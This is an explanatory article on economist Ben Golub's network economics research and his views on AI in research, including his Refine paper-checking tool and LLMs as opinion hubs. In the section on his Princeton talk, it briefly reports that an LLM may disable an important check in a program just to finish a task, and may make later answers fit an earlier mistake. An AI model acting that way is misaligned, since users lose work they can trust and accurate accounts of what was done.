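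The patterns that are easiest to detect are also the best to subsidize. When a monopolist sells a single product with a straight-line demand curve, each dollar of subsidy brings the firm $1 and consumers 50 cents, for a net gain of 50 cents. When a subsidy follows a strong pattern across many products, each dollar brings producers about $2 and consumers almost nothing, for a net gain of about $1. Prices barely fall, but because the products support one another's sales, even a slight drop makes people buy much more. The authority could collect some of the producers' gains through fees and pass them on to consumers.

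Galeotti and colleagues simulated a market with 256 products, running the simulation 500 times at each strength of the pattern. When the pattern was too weak to stand out from the noise, the typical gain was close to zero and some subsidies did more harm than good. Once the pattern was strong enough, the gain was close to the full $1 in nearly every run.

This answers the objection only in part. Galeotti and colleagues proved that in some markets without a strong enough pattern, no policy can reliably earn more than a negligible return. Even when the pattern is strong enough, it may be impossible to guarantee consumers any fixed share of the spending. Their results also cover only small taxes and subsidies. They suggest testing whether a real market has a strong enough pattern by designing a subsidy with one set of estimates and checking it against an independent set. If the pattern is strong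 enough, the net gain predicted from the second set should also be close to $1 per dollar spent.

### Why people do not ask

In the models so far, effects pass along every link automatically, but information often moves only if somebody asks for it. In 2016 India suddenly withdrew its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, a policy known as demonetization, and many people were unsure of the rules. Golub, Abhijit Banerjee, Emily Breza and Arun Chandrasekhar compared ways of informing villages about them. They gave the information broadly in some villages and to only a few people in others. They also varied whether the village knew who had received it.

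When villagers knew who had the information, giving it to only a few people worked better than giving it to many. Golub's summary reports that with only a few people informed, villagers talked more about demonetization, knew the rules better and made better choices in a decision where understanding the rules helped. Announcing who had the information helped when only a few people had it but backfired when many did. People were probably embarrassed to ask questions when everyone knew they had received the information, because asking suggested that they had not understood it. When only a few people had it, others could ask them without embarrassment.

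Chandrasekhar, Golub and He Yang tested this fear more directly in a 2019 working paper. Participants had three days to get information from a partner. For some participants but not others, needing the information was a sign of low cognitive ability. Low-ability participants in that group were 55% less likely to ask than those in the other group.

The researchers also told some partners about the participant's ability in advance, so that asking would reveal nothing new about it. This helped them distinguish the fear of revealing low ability from the shame of asking someone who already knows. The fear mattered more overall, but shame was especially strong between socially close people, including members of the same caste. The estimated size of each effect depends on the assumptions of their model, whereas the 55% figure comes from comparing the groups.

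These results show a limitation of DeGroot updating, which assumes that everyone learns their neighbors' opinions in every round. People may tell one another much less than a map of who knows whom would suggest. The kind of relationship also matters. In a later field experiment in Indian villages, Golub, Chandrasekhar, Vasu Chaudhary and Jackson found that the network of who advises whom predicted the spread of information better than any other single type of tie.

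### Adding up the ripples

Golub's survey describes its applications as "something rippling through a network". If a matrix M lists the direct effects of people or firms on one another, the total effect is I + M + M² + …, where I stands for the original change, M for the first round of responses and M² for the second. When the ripples die out, this sum equals (I − M)⁻¹. The same sum gives Maya's 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1.67 and North Bank's paper value of 90 + 45 + 22.5 + … = 180. The eigenvalues of M show which patterns the ripples amplify and whether the ripples die out. The supply-chain equation also comes from applying one rule repeatedly, from suppliers to their customers, though it is not a simple sum. The survey does not cover the Indian experiments, in which a ripple could stop because someone was too embarrassed to ask.

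The survey also covers work by Elliott and Golub (2019) on public goods, such as cuts in pollution that benefit several countries. They built a matrix of how much each country values the others' efforts relative to its own costs. They showed that all the countries can gain by doing more together if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. A country that offers only small benefits may still be essential to a deal if, without it, the countries that help others would get nothing in return. Golub suggests combining this work with the methods for noisy data, since negotiators rarely know exactly how much each country would gain.

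## How did Golub come to comment on AI, and what does Golub say?

Golub's first experience of a technology company was at Quora, a question-and-answer website co-founded by Adam D'Angelo, a friend from Caltech. Golub told Benzel and Fradkin that he spent six or eight months there, starting when it had about 27 employees. He had been a very active user and helped with moderation. Then D'Angelo, who reads economics texts for fun, became curious about giving Quora its own currency.

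Well-known people with little time to spare wrote many of the answers on early Quora, and other users could bid credits for their attention. Golub advised on the basics of the system, such as how many credits to issue. He also had to defend the idea to engineers who wondered why people should express what they wanted through a single number.

Quora dropped the credits after Golub had left. He thinks a currency can draw so much attention that it crowds out people's other reasons for taking part. Even so, he told Benzel and Fradkin that internal markets, such as one for a company's computing time, would be much more worth trying once LLMs could be trusted to negotiate contracts. In December 2025, he thought they could not be trusted to do so. Fradkin objected that a chief executive might set up such a market and then dislike which team bought the most. Golub agreed that it might be simpler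 to have an AI judge the teams' requests directly.

Golub also knew people who went on to build AI. John Schulman, whom many credit as a creator of ChatGPT, is another friend from Caltech, and Joel Lewenstein, who sat next to Golub at Quora, became head of design at Anthropic. But Golub had never expected to start a company himself.

In 2023 Golub began posting threads about AI on social media. One was about teaching with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Another was about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. It referred to the moral philosopher Derek Parfit and to implementation theory, the branch of economics that asks which rules will lead self-interested people to a desired outcome.

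That June, a thread explained what was wrong with a widely shared result. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (2023) had collected 4,550 questions from the courses MIT requires for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. It reported that GPT-3.5 could answer a third of them, and that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, got a perfect score on a test set. Three MIT seniors, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, showed that some of the test questions were impossible to answer as written. They also found that GPT-4 could keep trying until its answer matched the official solution. A student who gets 60% of answers right would score about 99% with five independent tries at each question. One of the paper's authors withdrew it nine days after its release.

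### Faster but more fragile

By late 2025 Golub was using AI heavily in his own research. He told Benzel and Fradkin that an LLM was like a fairly expert consultant on subjects outside his usual work. Economic theorists rarely need new mathematics, and much of their skill lies in finding an existing result, learning enough of it and using it correctly. Golub expected better search alone to speed this up enormously.

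But he also thought AI was making research more fragile. A researcher who owes a coauthor a section can now have an LLM write one that easily passes for real work. According to Markus' Academy's summary of his Princeton talk, researchers used to find many of their mistakes by engaging slowly and deeply with a project, so working faster leaves more errors undetected.

Small lapses add up in a long argument. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and one bad step ruins it. If the author gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the whole proof is right about 90% of the time. At 99% per step, it is right only about 37% of the time.

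*AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that 25–50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026. Golub had said he would like to see whether science was visibly speeding up. In June, Goldsmith-Pinkham found no explosion in the number of economics papers. By September, the number of working papers had grown substantially, while submissions to journals and conferences had risen less. These counts don't show whether economists are learning faster or just writing more.

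In the Princeton talk, Golub advised economists to treat an LLM as a brilliant junior assistant with little grasp of the project's larger purpose. It may, for example, disable an important check in a program just to finish the task. For a proof, he suggested asking the model to read the existing work, write background notes, plan a strategy, and only then write the proof. After a wrong answer, he recommended editing the prompt or starting a new chat rather than arguing, because the model may make its later answers fit the mistake.

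Some of what he said that month is already out of date. Newer models have overtaken the two he recommended, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He also said that the tools for turning ordinary proofs into ones a computer can check were very uneven. They worked well in number theory, but in algebraic geometry many basic results were missing, so users had to decide which unproved steps to accept. He thought using these tools made little sense for an economist checking a draft, but he wanted Refine to certify proofs in economic theory as soon as the technology allowed.

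The technology Golub was waiting for has advanced very quickly. In 2026 AI produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, though that doesn't show that checking an ordinary economics paper has become easy. In May 2026 Golub called for a "certification layer" for technical work. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model's assumptions, but even a perfect certificate wouldn't show that the assumptions fit a real market.

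### What Refine does

Golub had long thought it a scandal that scholars had much worse tools than software engineers. He and Calvó López set out to build a better one. Golub says about 90% of its early feedback was "slop". They improved it by showing it to academic friends, who complained freely. Manusights, which sells a competing service, dates the tool's launch to October 2025.

An author uploads a paper and gets back a list of comments like those of a very pedantic referee. According to *Refine (refine.ink)*, an entry in a catalog of research tools, the review takes about 20 to 40 minutes, with more than two hours of computing done in parallel. The software looks for gaps in proofs, mistakes in statistics or methods, and places where the text contradicts the tables.

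Golub's examples in the Princeton talk included inconsistent definitions and two common problems in empirical work. One is clustering. If a study covers 10,000 students in 50 schools, and whole schools adopt a policy, the students in each school are not independent evidence about it. Treating them as independent can make the results look far more precise than they are. The other problem concerns instrumental variables, which economists use to separate cause from coincidence. For example, to learn how education affects earnings, a researcher might compare people who grew up near a college with people who grew up far from one. This works only if growing up near a college does not affect earnings in some other way, and a good referee will ask whether it does.

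In December 2025, Refine often could not read tables and figures properly, a serious problem for empirical papers, whose main results are usually in tables. According to Manusights, Refine's FAQ still said in May 2026 that it did not verify citations or read figures, and that it ignored equations inside images.

Golub used network economics to sell Refine. Until the end of November 2025, when a referred friend paid for a review, the friend and the customer who referred them each got a free one. As with a rumor, the threshold for self-sustaining growth is one new customer for each existing one. If each customer brings in an average of 0.9 more, every initial customer eventually leads to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 customers, and at 0.95 the total is 20. Golub thought Refine was at about 1, where even a slightly more generous reward could bring in many more customers. Through the program,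 the founders also found the customers who were best at promoting Refine, whom they could not have picked out in advance. One of them, the economist Joshua Gans, earned about 35 free reviews.

### How good is it?

Golub's warning about fragile research is also a reason to buy Refine, so his word alone is not enough to show that the problem is real. On the podcast, he called Refine's testing "seat of the pants" and acknowledged that the company could not yet confidently measure precision (the share of reported errors that are real) or recall (the share of real errors that the tool reports).

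The company did have a small set of papers whose errors it already knew, and it ran Refine on them after every model update. It also ran Refine and rival tools on the same papers and asked Google's Gemini which review was better. But an LLM judge may miss the same errors as the tools it is judging.

One of Refine's engineers worried when an upgraded version made only six comments on a paper, where weaker models made 50. Golub thought this was good news, because the author had already used Refine and fixed the mistakes. Fewer comments could mean a cleaner paper or a less thorough reading, and the only way to find out which is to test Refine on papers with known errors.

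Users have reviewed Refine very favorably. Benzel was shocked by the price, but Refine found a technical error in a paper he had recently submitted, and he thought ChatGPT would have missed that kind of error a few months earlier. The economist John Cochrane tried Refine on a booklet about inflation and ranked its comments with the best he had received in his career, in a passage Kling quotes in *John Cochrane gets AI-pilled*. In testimonials, the theorists Omer Tamuz and Drew Fudenberg reported that it found subtle mathematical errors that would take experts many hours to find, even with a chatbot's help.

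These authors know their papers well enough to judge whether a comment is right. But they cannot count the errors that both they and Refine missed, so their praise is much better evidence of how often Refine's comments are right than of how many errors it catches. Happy customers are also more likely to speak up, and some had a stake in the product. Gans, for example, later wrote about AI in refereeing in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (2026).

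It is also unclear how much Refine adds to the AI models it runs on. Kling asked Claude Opus 4.6, on a $20-a-month plan, to write a referee report on Cochrane's booklet. In *The Wrapper Model*, Kling predicted that people who are used to AI will abandon products built on other companies' models and use the models directly. A reader replied that Refine had published a benchmark on which it beat unaided models by a wide margin, but that is the company's own test. According to the catalog entry in May 2026, Refine's code was closed and nobody had published a systematic comparison.

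The largest public exercise so far was conducted jointly with *The Economist*, which Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. Refine randomly selected 100 papers from those the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. It checked them with several leading AI models, and a human reviewer then looked over the results for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error. Because the sample was only 100 papers, the true share with a grave error could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

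If the grave errors are real, the result is strong evidence that human referees miss important problems. It does not measure Refine's precision, because humans checked only for serious errors, or its recall, because nobody knows what else was wrong with the papers. It was also not independent, since Refine chose the sample and ran the tests. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a problem. In March 2026, Golub had said that Refine was finding problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed, according to a column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026).

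*The Economist* also reported an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University on papers in economic theory. Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace the human judgment that finds it. The experiment tested AI in general, but it suggests that recall, the share of real flaws found, may be the weaker side of tools like Refine.

Journals have nevertheless begun to use Refine. In August 2026 the American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the journal that honored Golub six times for refereeing, told its members that it had partnered with Refine. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, wrote that the AEA would run the tool on papers when editors had invited a revision or were seriously considering it. The AEA will not use it to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. Refine announced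 that the Econometric Society was using the tool too, in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026).

The AEA's rules are more cautious than some editors' own habits. Golub told Benzel and Fradkin that editors sometimes ran suspicious submissions through Refine and then rejected them with more confidence. Under the AEA's policy, authors see the comments and may ignore any they do not find useful, so a false alarm takes only some of their time. A missed error leaves the paper no worse than before, unless referees check less carefully because they expect Refine to catch mistakes. Authors in the AEA's pilot were overwhelmingly in favor.

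### Artists and cancer biologists

For decades, a mathematical model was partly a sign of effort. Economists with ideas about society had to work out the mathematics, which discouraged people who were not serious. Fradkin pointed out that AI weakens this filter and said that Gans had been writing a paper a week.

Golub thinks too many theorists react to AI like an artist who makes jewel-like theories and may be sad that anyone can now produce something that looks similar at first glance. He contrasted this with a cancer biologist whose laboratory technique has just become automatic, and who will mostly be excited that a cure might come sooner. He said that what economic theory has achieved is "quite bad" on the whole, so theorists should use the new tools on questions whose answers would be truly valuable. In an earlier thread, probably from September 2025, he had urged young theorists to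 study the economics of AI.

Mathematicians have seen AI go further in their field, and their reaction shows how hard this attitude can be to keep. After the Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Steven Strogatz said in an interview that some colleagues were exhilarated but most were feeling grief (quoted in Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026, *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*). Strogatz wondered what the point of the work now was. The biologist in Golub's example does not have to ask this, because patients still need a cure. An economist working on poverty or bank failures can feel the same way, but it is harder to say what practical problem a theory of bargaining would solve.

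That also makes bad work harder to spot. A polished but empty model may remain accepted for years because there is no test as clear as whether a doctor's patients recover. Golub responds that the technology that produces slop can also help reject it, which is again an argument for Refine.

So far, AI has not made good economics papers easy to produce. *The Economist* reported on APE, a project in which AI agents write economics papers. An AI checker found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 APE papers. Another study found that APE papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas, not their execution. If that lasts, economists whose main strength is technique have the most to lose. Golub's advice to look for more valuable questions would then be sensible even for theorists who do mourn the craft.

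### A hub that everyone consults

Golub's early work with Jackson applies quite directly to AI. In DeGroot updating, the mistakes of a person with a large share of the influence remain in everyone's final opinion. Benzel suggested that an LLM now has this kind of influence, and asked whether the owners of the few most important LLMs could use them to sway opinion. Golub agreed, saying that if a model has a liberal bias, that bias will get into a lot of people's opinions.

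But Golub added an exception. A hub that collects everyone's information accurately and broadcasts the result is one of the most efficient ways for a society to learn. Imagine that 10,000 people estimate a number, each with an independent error of typically 10 points, and then all adopt the hub's answer:

| The hub's answer | Typical error afterward |
|---|---|
| One person's guess | 10 |
| The average of all the guesses | 0.1 |
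| The average plus a slant of 5 points | 5 |

Even the slanted hub halves the typical person's error, so people have good reason to consult it. But now everyone is wrong in the same direction.

Golub compared a good LLM to a pollster. Ordinary pollsters can cover only a few questions with numerical answers, while an LLM can sum up what people have written about almost anything. He found some AI companies' self-importance irritating but admired their efforts to make their models good aggregators. Benzel asked whether companies should train models to hold the median opinion on every social issue. Golub thought not, because most people do not have coherent views on public issues, and averaging those views as numbers would produce garbage.

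A common source can also give people a shared set of facts. Golub thinks the evening television news once did this in America, and that TikTok helped break up that shared set. ChatGPT might partly restore it. He said two people at an academic dinner disagreed about whether most people would rank MIT above Caltech, and settled it by asking ChatGPT.

Fradkin doubted that ChatGPT is a single source, because it draws on each user's earlier conversations and may tell two people different things. Golub accepted that personal instructions could change the answers completely. But he thought nearly everyone will have the big models in common until the market offers a specialized LLM for every taste.

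Benzel also worried about a loop in which people write books after consulting an LLM and later LLMs learn from those books. Golub had not worked through this, but the double counting in DeGroot updating suggests how errors could build up. Suppose each new model answers 2 points above the average of what people write, and people give half their weight to the model and half to their own evidence, which is right on average. The first model is 2 points too high, which raises what people write by 1 point, so the next model is 3 points too high. The model's error settles at 4 points. If people gave the model 90% of their weight, it would settle at 20.

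Golub said that how much people really rely on LLMs in this way is an empirical question, and he saw a new way to study it. Researchers such as John Horton have tested how well an LLM can imitate a single person, and Golub wanted to know whether a group of LLMs could imitate a community.
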